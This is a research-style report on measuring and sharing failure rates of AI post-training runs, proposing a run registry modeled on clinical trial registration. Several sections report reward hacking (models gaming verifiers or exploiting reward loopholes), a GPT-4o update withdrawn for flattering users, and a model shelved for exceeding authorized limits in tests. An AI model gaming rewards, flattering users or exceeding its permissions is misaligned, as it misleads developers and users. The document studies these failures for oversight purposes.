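# Proposals for sharing statistics on failed post-training runs between AI developers

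## What is a failed post-training run, and why is the failure rate unknown?

Post-training is the second main stage in building an AI language model. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. The pretrained model can continue a passage plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training is further training to change that behaviour. Some runs succeed and their models end up in products. A run can fail because it crashes, because the model starts producing gibberish, or because the final model scores well on the developer's own measure but serves users badly. Developers write mostly about the runs that worked, so nobody outside the companies knows what share fail.

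### How post-training works

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the recipe behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The developer first trains the pretrained model on roughly 10,000 instructions paired with good answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From this human preference data the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people would like it. In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The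 algorithm tries to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where x is a prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π₀ the model at the start of this step. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. Researchers call the model in this setting a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

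For mathematics and programming, a developer can often train a model without a reward model. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests, and the result is the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Current recipes have many more steps than InstructGPT's. Several developers now train specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one model. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4. A released model can therefore require ten or more runs even if none fail.

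A post-training run is one continuous attempt to change a pretrained model's behaviour by further training. During the run, the software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. If a machine breaks down, engineers restart from the latest checkpoint, and the restart counts as part of the same run as long as nobody has changed the settings. A sweep is a group of runs that a developer launches side by side, varying one or two settings, such as the learning rate, to see which values work best. The developer usually stops the weaker runs early, as planned. A computing cluster's job list may show a restart, a run from a sweep and a full-length run as the same kind of job, so even counting runs requires interpretation.

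### Kinds of failure

A failed run is one that does not produce an acceptable model. The causes of failure have almost nothing in common, so calling a run "failed" means little without giving the cause.

The clearest case of a failed run is an infrastructure crash, in which a processor fails, memory runs out, or the software in which the model practises its tasks will not start. Crashes cost money but do not show whether the training method was sound.

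In divergence or collapse, the machines work but the training itself goes wrong. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, documents one such run. Over 29 logged steps, the training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and the reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014. Someone then stopped the run manually. Infrastructure faults could not explain the collapse, because setup failures appeared more than ten steps after the decline began and never exceeded 1.6% of attempts in the later steps. The researchers also saw a growing mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them, but could not tell whether it helped cause the collapse or resulted from it. So even a closely examined run may be hard to classify under a single label.

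Reward hacking looks different on a developer's screen because the reward goes up. The model earns high reward in ways its designers did not intend, while the quality they wanted stalls or falls. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that passed an automatic test rose from 69.5% to 99.4% during training, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeats showed the same pattern. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), distinguishes the estimated reward, which training maximizes, from the unknown true utility, which the developer wants. Lambert calls the problem over-optimization and separates it from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new ones, whereas an over-optimized model really has improved its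 score, but the score no longer tracks the developer's goal.

The threshold for failure is less obvious than that experiment suggests. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) dates the onset of hacking to the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit a loophole. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead requires two signals to pass their thresholds together: the gap between a deliberately biased reward and a clean one, and the presence of the shortcut among high-scoring answers. Under the *SimHack* rule, a run in which 30% of answers exploit a loophole has not reached onset, but a developer might well refuse to ship the resulting model.

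Misconfiguration, meaning that someone set the run up wrongly, can be hard to spot because the run may finish without any alarm. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a field guide drawn from runs on one or a few processors, has a chapter on a bug in masking, which determines which parts of a text the model learns from. The bug silently ruins supervised training. If nobody finds it, the developer will probably record the run as a weak result from a sound method.

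Finally, a run can finish normally and produce a model that the developer rejects on quality or safety. That verdict depends on which tests the developer ran, and it can change later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model flattered users and agreed with nearly anything. The offline benchmarks had looked good and trial users had preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery. The run would have counted as a success on the day of release, but by the end of the month the model had been rejected. It was arguably a case of reward hacking too, since a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards.

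### The dispute over what comes first

The failure rate bears on a disagreement among AI safety researchers about how much reward hacking threatens the whole approach. They disagree partly about whether training usually reaches a reasonable policy before reward hacking sets in.

Those who think it does see reward hacking as mostly a waste of computing time. In their view, the model learns what the reward was meant to teach early in training, and learns to exploit the reward's flaws only later, under heavy optimization. Developers who stop in time therefore don't need a reward model that can withstand unlimited optimization. They can also collect new human comparisons during training to correct the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy has begun to give.

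The opposing worry concerns harder tasks. Current RLHF may mainly bring out abilities that the pretrained model already has, which takes comparatively little training. Teaching a model to do something well beyond the human examples it learned from would take far more. Fresh human judgements might be too slow and expensive to collect to keep up with that training. The model would then exploit the reward before it had learned the skill, so no rule for when to stop training would help.

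Published descriptions of training give the first camp some support. Lambert calls over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF, but says the true objective improves before it worsens, which implies a peak. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) also treats hacking as inevitable if training goes on long enough, and presents a wider window for stopping as an advantage of its method. But even the peak may be too low to be useful. Deng and colleagues also found that the onset of hacking varied between training recipes and between repeats of the same recipe, and that a model's initial tendency to hack did not determine it. A few well-studied runs therefore cannot show what usually happens, which requires knowing the outcomes of a large, unselected set of runs.

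A run in which the model learns to hack its reward can still produce a usable model if the developer uses early stopping. The developer tests the model at intervals with an evaluation separate from the training reward, and saves a checkpoint each time. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates this for a shared computing platform by ending a run after two consecutive declines in the evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint, which predates the decline. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when a detector signalled reward hacking substantially improved a model trained against an ordinary reward model.

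The rescue works only if the developer tests often enough and for the right thing. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, evaluating after every 5% of a run's progress saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o update, but the evaluations did not measure flattery.

### One project, several failure rates

Suppose a developer starts 40 runs during a project. Twelve crash, eight belong to a sweep that the developer cuts short, five end in reward hacking, and 15 produce an acceptable model. Each rate below is a correct calculation from these facts. For the fourth row, suppose also that three of the five reward-hacking runs had an acceptable earlier checkpoint.

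| What counts as a failure | Failures | Compared with | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 5 | 40 runs started | 12.5% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 20 runs that the developer let finish | 25% |
| Any run that ended without an acceptable model | 25 | 40 runs started | 62.5% |
| Reward hacking with no acceptable earlier checkpoint | 2 | 20 runs that the developer let finish | 10% |
| A project that got no model | 0 | 1 project | 0% |

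A company that wanted to look competent could report a failure rate of zero, and a critic could report 62.5%, and both would be telling the truth. The denominator of a failure rate is the number of runs started, or otherwise at risk of failing. Restarts can change this number. If engineers had resumed all 12 crashed jobs, and those jobs finished among the other 28, the project really had 28 runs, and five cases of hacking would be 18% of them.

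The fourth row is the most relevant to the dispute about timing. Of the 20 runs that went far enough to be informative, 18 reached an acceptable policy at some point. The crashed runs are left out because nobody can say how they would have turned out. The 15 good runs do not prove that their recipes were safe from hacking, since the developer may have stopped before it began, so any rate should be reported with the length of the runs. The three rescued runs appear in the figures only if the developer kept the earlier checkpoints and went back to test them, which a team has little reason to do once it has a model it likes.

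### Why outsiders cannot work out the rate

Selective reporting means that whether a run is published depends on how it turned out. Verma describes the field's published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked". In the example above, a technical report on the best of the 15 good models would cover only one run, which succeeded.

A developer can be open about one run without revealing how often its runs fail. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of Xiaomi models, puts confirmed reward hacking below 2% of trajectories (a trajectory is one attempt by the model at one task). That figure is useful information about the final reinforcement learning run, which Xiaomi kept, but it doesn't show how many earlier runs Xiaomi abandoned, or why.

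Selection can also overrepresent failures. Researchers who study reward hacking often try to induce it by building loopholes into the training tasks or biasing the reward, as Deng and colleagues did with their coding exercises. Such experiments are good evidence about how hacking develops, but they are useless as a sample of ordinary training, and adding them to the success stories in company reports would not produce a balanced average.

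Counting complaints does not give the failure rate either. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, found that 48 of 7,075 public threads (0.7%) about seven open-source training frameworks reported a training failure. But most users with a broken run never post about it, and nobody knows how many runs users started. The count could also rise because training became less reliable or because more people took it up.

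Researchers who need the rate therefore have to assume one. Zhang and colleagues assumed in their simulator that 60% of RLHF runs end in hacking, then tried shares from 20% to 80%. Their own stopping rule kept working across that range. But when a cruder rule stopped every RLHF run at 65% of its length, the proportion of stops that caught a hacked run rose from 20% to 78% as the assumed share rose. Whether the cruder rule is reasonable depends on the actual share of runs that end in hacking, which the simulation could not supply.

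Five mechanisms might supply the missing data. Most existing proposals for them concern incidents, models or scientific experiments and would need adapting to failed runs. A run registry is a list in which a developer enters every run when it starts, regardless of outcome. A standard failure log records how a run ended and why, in a fixed format. In preregistration, a developer commits to a time-stamped plan and success criteria for a run before training begins. Confidential reporting would let developers disclose failures to a trusted body that keeps the details private. In an independent audit, outside examiners check a developer's claims against the configurations, metrics and job records of all its runs.

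## What do published records show about how often runs fail?

No published source appears to give the share of ordinary post-training runs that fail. The public evidence consists of complaints from users of open-source software, percentages of bad answers, repeated experiments, and accounts of individual runs that went wrong. Most of this evidence is about something other than the number of runs, and the researchers who did count runs had chosen them to answer questions other than how often runs fail.

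### Complaints about open-source training software

Pan's October 2026 study has the broadest scope. It covers seven open-source frameworks, the software packages that researchers and some companies use to run reinforcement learning on language models. The developers of GLM-4.5, Ring-1T and Nemotron 3 Ultra, each with at least 355 billion parameters, all used one of the seven.

Users of the frameworks ask questions and report problems in public threads. Pan took the 7,075 issues and discussions opened between January 2025 and October 2026 and searched their titles and the start of each opening post for keywords tied to 13 known training failures. The search returned 648 matches. One reader then went through the matches and counted a thread only if the person who opened it had seen the failure in a run. Most turned out to be software bugs, questions about usage or requests for features. The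 48 that remained named these failures:

| Failure | Threads reporting it | Papers proposing a general method against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse or divergence with no cause named | 23 | not counted |
| Mismatch between the probabilities in generation and in training | 12 | 20 |
| Drift in the length of answers | 5 | 167 |
| Training on answers from an outdated copy of the model | 3 | 52 |
| KL penalty that keeps growing | 3 | not counted |
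| Groups of answers that all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them | 1 | 109 |
| Instability in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network at a time | 1 | 6 |
| Rewards too rare to learn from | 0 | 218 |
| Loss of diversity in answers | 0 | 156 |

Nearly half the users described only a symptom, such as a reward that suddenly dropped to zero, so any of those 23 cases could belong in another row. The table's zero counts are also hard to interpret. Researchers have written 218 papers about rewards that are too rare to learn from, yet no user in the matched threads complained of the problem. That zero probably reflects what people choose to post about, since a model that merely fails to improve gives its user no obvious malfunction to report.

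Reward hacking is missing from the table because it was not one of the 13 failures on Pan's list. This count therefore provides no evidence in the dispute over whether a model usually reaches a reasonable policy before it starts to hack.

The search may also have missed many reports. Pan found no training failures in a random sample of 250 threads that the keywords had not matched, but by a common statistical rule of thumb, zero cases in 250 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/250, or 1.2%. Among the 6,427 unmatched threads, that would allow for roughly 77 missed reports, more than the 48 that the search found. Pan therefore treats the counts as lower bounds. Even a complete count would measure threads rather than runs, and a user might open one thread after ten failed runs.

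### Rates per response and rates per run

Many papers do publish percentages that look like failure rates. What they mean depends on the unit:

| A failure rate of 5% per... | means that... |
|---|---|
| response | 5 of every 100 answers are bad, though every run may have produced a usable model |
| checkpoint transition | the model got worse between one checkpoint and the next in 5 of every 100 cases |
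| run | 5 of every 100 runs that developers started have failed |
| model | developers rejected 5 of every 100 finished candidates for release |

Papers on reward hacking usually give a rate per response. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that read images to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Their "reward hacking rate" is the fraction of a trained model's answers that a larger judge model classified as hacking. Under a reward that scored only the structure of an answer and strongly favoured refusals, the rate was 42.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters and 18.3% for one with 32 billion. Ambiguous questions raised the smaller model's rate to 48.1%.

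These percentages do not show whether a run failed, and no cut-off in the hacking rate would convert them into failure rates. The judge also compared each answer with the one the model would have given before reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model's answers were worse in 54.9% of those comparisons, so a developer would probably have rejected it, even though fewer than one in five of its answers were hacked. When Yao and colleagues switched to a reward that also checked answers against reference keywords, a model of the same size still hacked 11.9% of the time, but its answers improved on average, so a developer might well have kept it.

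In the three main training runs in *LEGO-RL*, technical faults forced the researchers to discard between 2.4% and 7.1% of the model's attempts at coding tasks. Most of these attempts ran out of time or had a software environment that would not start. All three runs still improved the model.

In one experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, all five repeats ended in reward hacking, a rate of 100% per run. The share of hacks among answers that passed the automatic test happened to be close to that, at 97.8% by the end. But that share was already 56.2% before reinforcement learning began, and each run sampled only 320 responses. The 100% is a real rate per run, but for short runs that started from a model already prone to hacking.

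Rates per checkpoint transition can mislead even more. Suppose there are 100 runs with 50 transitions each, and the model gets worse in 100 of the 5,000 transitions. The rate is 2% whether every run got worse once or two runs got worse at every transition and the other 98 never did. Bad transitions probably cluster, since a model that has begun to collapse often keeps collapsing, but the percentage alone isn't enough to tell how much. A single decline may also be noise that disappears at the next checkpoint.

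### Repeated runs

The direct way to measure the failure rate is to repeat a training run many times and count the failures. For each repeat, researchers usually change the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in a run, such as which answers the model samples.

Reinforcement learning results can depend heavily on the random seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), which predates today's language models, describes training a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and different seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the group averages (p = 0.0016), so one method could have been mistaken for two. The paper also notes that reporting only the best few of several trials was not uncommon.

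Some post-training is just as erratic. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two training objectives, using three random seeds for each. For one objective, the measured effect on the model's behaviour was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a single run could have shown a positive or a negative effect depending on the seed.

Other papers report much steadier results. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical runs of a coding agent, whose scores differed by about 1.6 points on one set of benchmarks and 2.0 on another. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers 18 runs, with three seeds for each combination of two model sizes and three versions of the training tests. Scores typically varied between seeds by half a point or less for the larger model and by up to about one point for the smaller.

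The results agree so closely that probably none of these 21 runs collapsed. This doesn't show that collapse is rare, because the researchers were repeating settings that had already worked, to check whether their main results were due to luck. The repeats in *OpenThoughts-Agent* include the run behind its headline checkpoint. These experiments therefore measure how often a recipe that worked once works again, which should be considerably more often than a new recipe works the first time.

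*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) has a fuller list, a table covering all 718 reinforcement learning runs in the paper. Hardly any other paper reports this total, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The table gives the number of runs in each experiment but not their outcomes, although one row refers to earlier runs that "did not take off".

Even the outcomes of all 718 runs would not give a general failure rate. In one experiment, the model was meant to learn a kind of play from its training games, and the 210 runs covered seven levels of rarity for that play, from one in ten to one in 10,000. If rarer play is harder to learn, the overall failure rate depends on how many runs the researchers did at each level, and more runs at the rarest level would have raised it.

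### Do runs usually get worse if they go on too long?

The most useful count for the dispute about timing would be the number of runs that passed their peak and then declined. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the standard account of that decline to Gao and colleagues (2023). The decline is a particular risk when the developer had little preference data for training the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues (2025) added that the problem worsens as the policy drifts away from the kinds of answers in that data. Both findings describe how runs decline, but neither shows how many ordinary runs last long enough to do so.

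In some newer experiments, scores did not fall. For *DyJR* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematics with four methods, three times each. In all 12 runs, the average score on six benchmarks was highest at the last checkpoint, step 240. The failure rate is therefore 0 out of 12 if failure means training past the peak score.

That mildly supports the view that models learn the intended behavior before they learn to exploit the reward. But I would not be surprised by a different result at step 2,400, and a program that checks mathematical answers probably has fewer loopholes than a reward model.

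*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that how often models exploited a known loophole in their reward depended heavily on the model. Most off-the-shelf models showed little inclination to use the loophole and could still benefit from the training. The researchers then mixed examples of hacking into the data that the models imitated before reinforcement learning. After that, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to exploit the loophole within 100 steps and eventually did so in more than 96% of their answers. Llama 3.1 8B, with the same preparation, stayed near zero throughout. A developer's failure rate could therefore change considerably if it switched base models or let some bad examples into its data.

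Counting such cases also requires a consistent way to decide when a run went bad. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tried 12 pairs of thresholds on each run and used the most common onset date. Five of the researchers then checked, without knowing the calculated dates, whether the shortcut was visible in the answers around that point. Developers could apply a similar procedure to ordinary runs if they had a clean reward for comparison, but the paper applied it only to runs with a planted bias.

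### A large sweep that includes its failures

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) published scores for many settings that did not work. They wanted models to write programs that were fast as well as correct, so their reward combined test results and running times. Their main comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model covers 26 training configurations. They stopped three of these at 5,000 steps, half the planned length, because on too many problems every sampled answer received the same reward, and training had become too slow.

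A further comparison covers 23 combinations of reward and testing method. All four combinations that rewarded speed alone produced models that solved none of the test problems. Counting only these as failures gives a failure rate of 17%. Training for correctness alone produced a model that solved 43.5% of the problems, and 12 of the 23 combinations fell short of that, so using it as the standard raises the failure rate to 52%. Several of those 12 models wrote fast, correct programs more often than the ordinary model did, so a developer who cared mostly about speed might not call them failures.

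Neither percentage applies to ordinary development. Chambon and colleagues had already removed many of the weakest candidate rewards with a simulator, which fed human-written programs through each reward and checked whether better programs earned higher scores. Screening made sense because one run of the smaller model occupied eight computing nodes for about a day, but it lowers the failure rate among the runs that start. The rate is also raised by the inclusion of a reward for speed alone, which few developers would expect to produce a useful model. Some entries average several runs, so the 23 combinations do not correspond to exactly 23 runs.

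The team then tried its better settings on models with 32 billion parameters, where a run needed 32 nodes for about a day and a half. The gains in speed mostly carried over, but the settings sometimes reduced correctness. One setting, which used only tests that human-written programs finish in under two seconds on average, had raised correctness on the small model from 43.5% to 46.9%. On the larger Qwen model, correctness was 48.2% with this setting, compared with 54.8% with ordinary training. A failure rate measured on small runs may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate of large ones.

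### Runs documented because they failed

The most detailed evidence concerns individual runs. *LEGO-RL* describes a collapsed run in which the coding agent gradually stopped acting. Early on, the agent averaged 18.9 turns per task, reading files, running commands and responding to the results, but by the end it took about one. It still wrote commands, but as ordinary text instead of tool calls, so nothing executed them. The researchers worked out a stopping rule that would have ended the run eight steps earlier.

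Two other runs in the paper failed without the model having learned anything bad. In one, the validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because of faults in the task setup, and only 60 of 172 attempts reached the tests. In the other, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the software that reads the model's tool calls was incompatible with it. Someone looking only at the rewards could easily mistake the first failure for a collapse of the policy.

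That makes three failed runs, alongside the three main runs that improved the model. These counts don't imply a 50% failure rate, because the researchers chose the failures to demonstrate their monitoring tool, and we can't tell from them how many other runs went normally. The researchers also had the resources for only one run of each main configuration, so they don't know how often their successes would repeat.

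Verma's field guide, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, catalogues failures in 16 chapters. It groups them by type, including collapse, reward problems, contaminated data and infrastructure faults, so that readers can look up what is going wrong in their own runs. The number of entries depends on how finely Verma divides the types. A fault that happened once and a fault that happened every week could each take up one entry.

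Accounts of successive attempts come closer to a count of runs. Verma made five versions of a search agent while trying to control its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the second and third. The fix in the fourth was not enough, and in the fifth, entropy settled into a damped oscillation. One could count four of the five attempts as failures, a rate of 80%.

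But each version was a response to the one before, and Verma had no reason to continue once the problem was under control. A series that stops at the first success contains exactly one success, however good or bad the method is, so the useful information is its length. Finding out what is typical would require the lengths of many series, including those abandoned without a success.

A verdict can also depend on the size of the test. One of Verma's rankings, based on 36 test samples, changed when Verma expanded the test to 500. In another case, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so someone judging by the reward alone would have recorded that run as a success.

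### What developers disclose about rejected models

Companies that train the largest models occasionally report what did not work. Pan read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models, each with at least 100 billion parameters, to see which of 13 widely adopted training methods the developers had used. Only two reports named one of these methods as tried and then dropped. The developers of MiniMax-M1 had tried a different limit on the size of training updates, and those of Ring-1T had tried a correction for the mismatch between generation and training. Pan looked only for these 13 methods, so the reports may describe other abandoned attempts. A dropped method could also mean one short test or dozens of failed runs.

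Sometimes the public learns that a developer has rejected a whole model. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the report, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

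GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear case of a developer rejecting a model after training, but it doesn't show how many runs failed. A model of this kind may be the product of many runs, most of which could have done what their engineers wanted. The report does not establish which run, if any, introduced the problem, or whether reward hacking contributed. OpenAI could also train the model further and release it later, and the project would then end in success.

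Calculating a failure rate per model would require knowing how many candidates OpenAI considered for release, and that number is not public. The rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra became news partly because a release was already planned. If OpenAI had rejected the model a few months earlier, before setting a release date, outsiders would probably never have heard of it.

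## Could a registry of training runs show how many were started?

A registry could supply the missing count of runs started if developers entered each run before they knew its outcome. No such registry appears to exist for post-training. The closest schemes in AI list models rather than training runs. Medical researchers have much more experience of registering attempts near their start. Clinical trial registries show how quickly a registry can fill and how many entries can stay unfinished.

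### How a run would enter and leave the registry

Whoever decides to start a run would have to register it, even if the computers belong to a cloud company. Similarly, in clinical trials, the duty to register usually falls on the sponsor, the organization that initiates a study and takes responsibility for it, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The rule for training runs and the other steps described here are adapted from trial registration.

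Developers would have to register each run before its first training step. The software that launches a job could do this automatically and receive a run number and a time stamp in return. US law gives sponsors of clinical trials until 21 days after the first patient enrolls to register, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The same grace period would not work for a run registry, because many post-training runs finish within a day or two and a developer could wait for the results and leave out the failures.

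An entry could list only the developer, a code name for the starting model, the type of training, the planned amount of computing, the planned end date, and the registry number of any earlier run it continues. Counting runs doesn't require the training data, the design of the reward or the learning rate, which are the details competitors would most like to see. Only the registry's staff would read individual entries. The public would see totals and could check whether a released model came from a registered run.

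When the run ended, the developer would choose an outcome from a fixed list, such as "acceptable model", "model rejected", "stopped as planned", "training went wrong" or "crashed". Nobody could delete an entry. If the developer later changed its assessment, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update, it would add a dated correction and leave the original outcome visible. If the developer had not reported an outcome by a set date after the run's planned end, the registry would mark the outcome as missing.

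Missing outcomes would make the failure rate less precise without making it useless. If N is the number of runs started, F the number of reported failures and M the number of missing outcomes, then

F/N ≤ failure rate ≤ (F + M)/N

If a registry lists 100 runs, of which 20 are reported as failures and 30 have no reported outcome, the failure rate is between 20% and 50%. This range holds only if the registry lists every run that was started. If developers can leave runs out, the registry can't be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate.

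### What existing AI schemes list

The most detailed proposal for a national AI registry comes from McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*. They wanted governments to keep a confidential database of the most powerful models, and developers to register each one before giving the public access. They measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. As an example, they suggested that a model should qualify if it met any of these conditions:

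- training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- training used at least 10¹⁴ tokens, the word fragments that models process;
- the model uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time when running;
- training used at least 10²³ FLOP and the model specializes in, or has shown dangerous abilities in, a high-risk area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The developer would report its contact details, the model's size and general architecture, the amount and types of training data, the hardware, security measures and the results of any tests it had run. To protect trade secrets, McKernon and colleagues asked for a description of the architecture too general for anyone to copy the model, and did not initially ask where the training data came from. Only approved government officials could read the entries. The public could only check whether a model was on the list. Businesses would have to check the list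 before using a qualifying model, and developers that failed to register would face fines, such as a percentage of annual turnover.

In one field of the proposal, the developer would report the computing used for a deployed model, including retraining, fine-tuning and post-training, to within 10%. But this is a single total per model, and it leaves out runs that contributed nothing to the released version.

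Even a complete total of training compute would not show most runs. Chambon and colleagues trained models to write fast programs, and their larger runs each took about a day and a half on 32 computing nodes. If each node held eight processors, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a fairly generous assumption, each run used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the permitted error of 10% is 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for roughly 750 such runs.

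Successful post-training runs might not get full entries either. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, computing power or training data by, say, 20%, if a dangerous capability increased by a similar margin, or if enough time had passed. For other versions, the developer would report only a name. Post-training typically uses far less computing power than the initial training, so many post-trained versions would appear only as names.

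McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration and decided against it for now. A developer cannot report a model's abilities or its total computing early in development, and many models go through rounds of development without ever reaching the public. Registering all of them would burden developers and officials. That is a reasonable objection to requiring a full description of each model, but it has less force against an automatic entry with six fields. Early registration would help measure a failure rate because it would include the models that never reach the public. McKernon and colleagues also thought that governments should eventually gain insight into models during development, as they already do with clinical trials.

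The EU's AI Act can require a developer to notify the European Commission about a general-purpose model before its training ends. The developer must do so within two weeks after the model meets the condition for "high-impact capabilities" or after it becomes known that the model will meet it (European Commission, *Article 52*). The law presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training computing exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers allocate computing in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

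Although it comes earlier, a notification still covers a model rather than each training run. A developer that had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining would notify the Commission once and could then start any number of post-training runs on the same model without notifying it again. A run of the size estimated above would use less than 1/750 of the threshold.

| | 2024 proposal | EU duty | Run registry |
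|---|---|---|---|
| What it lists | models, in families | models | runs |
| Trigger | public release of a qualifying model | meeting the condition, or knowing that the model will meet it | decision to start a run |
| Deadline | before release | two weeks after the trigger | before the first training step |
| Abandoned post-training run | no entry | normally no entry | an entry with an outcome |

A US plan came closer to listing work in progress. McKernon and colleagues describe a September 2024 Commerce Department document that would have required developers to report qualifying activities every quarter, including those projected for the next six months. President Biden's 2023 executive order had called for reports on ongoing and planned training, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order's threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, so it too would have missed most individual post-training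 runs.

### What counts as one run

A run registry needs a much lower threshold, and any threshold will exclude some runs. If developers had to register every five-minute test, failed tests could vastly outnumber the serious attempts. A higher threshold would leave out the small experiments in which developers discard most bad ideas. A fixed threshold would also stop covering equivalent runs as training became more efficient. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight to nine months. If that held for post-training, developers could match a run just above today's threshold in two years with only about a sixth to an eighth as much computing, and would not have to register it.

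The threshold should apply to the computing a developer plans to use, because failed runs often stop early. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had planned all 40 runs at the same size, just above the threshold. A rule based on planned computing would list all 40, and the share that produced no acceptable model would be 62.5%. A rule based on computing actually used would list only the 20 runs that finished, and the figure would fall to 25%.

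A developer could also split one long run into several short ones, each below the threshold. To address this, a registry could add up the post-training computing of a run and all the earlier runs that it continues. EU guidance takes a similar approach to smaller models made from larger ones. When deciding whether a compressed model counts as general-purpose, the Commission includes the computing used for the original, as Technology's Legal Edge explains.

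Restarts and branches need rules of their own. A branch is a run that starts from another run's checkpoint with different settings. One workable set of rules would be:

| What the developer does | New entry? |
|---|---|
| Resumes from a checkpoint after a crash, with the same settings | No |
| Returns to a checkpoint and changes the learning rate | Yes, with the number of the original run |
| Launches a sweep of eight runs | Eight entries that share a group number |
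| Repeats a run with a new random seed | Yes, linked to the first |

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, counts a trial at several hospitals as one trial if they all follow the same protocol (Zarin, Tse and Ide, *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, 2005). Those hospitals usually contribute patients to a shared result. Repeated training runs, by contrast, each produce their own model, and one may collapse while another succeeds, so a single entry for all of them would hide the failures.

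The links between entries would let a reader count a run and its branches as one attempt. Otherwise, branches could distort the rate, since a developer with one good run could branch it ten times shortly before it ended and record ten more successes.

An exemption for exploratory runs may be the hardest loophole to close, because a developer could call every run exploratory and change the label once one worked. Medical journal editors made a similar exemption in 2005 for early trials of how the body processes a drug and whether it is toxic. Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007) recount in *Update on Trials Registration* that the editors reversed this decision for trials that began enrolling from July 2008, partly because early trials can reveal safety problems. A run registry could allow the exploratory label but still require an entry for each run, and forbid changing the label after the run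 starts. Readers could then calculate the failure rate with and without exploratory runs.

### What trial registration achieved

In 1997, Congress required trials of drugs for serious diseases to be registered, and the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. The Food and Drug Administration checked three months in 2004 and found that the National Institutes of Health had registered 95% of the required trials it funded, while drug companies had registered only 66% of theirs, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*.

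A committee representing 12 medical journals then announced that the journals would publish a new trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. Trials already under way had until September 13, 2005 to register. Between May 20 and October 11 of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. Zarin and colleagues found that most of the increase came just before and after the deadline. Universities, foundations and similar bodies had registered 273 trials of treatments by May and 4,825 by October. By April 2007, the registry held more than 40,000 trials.

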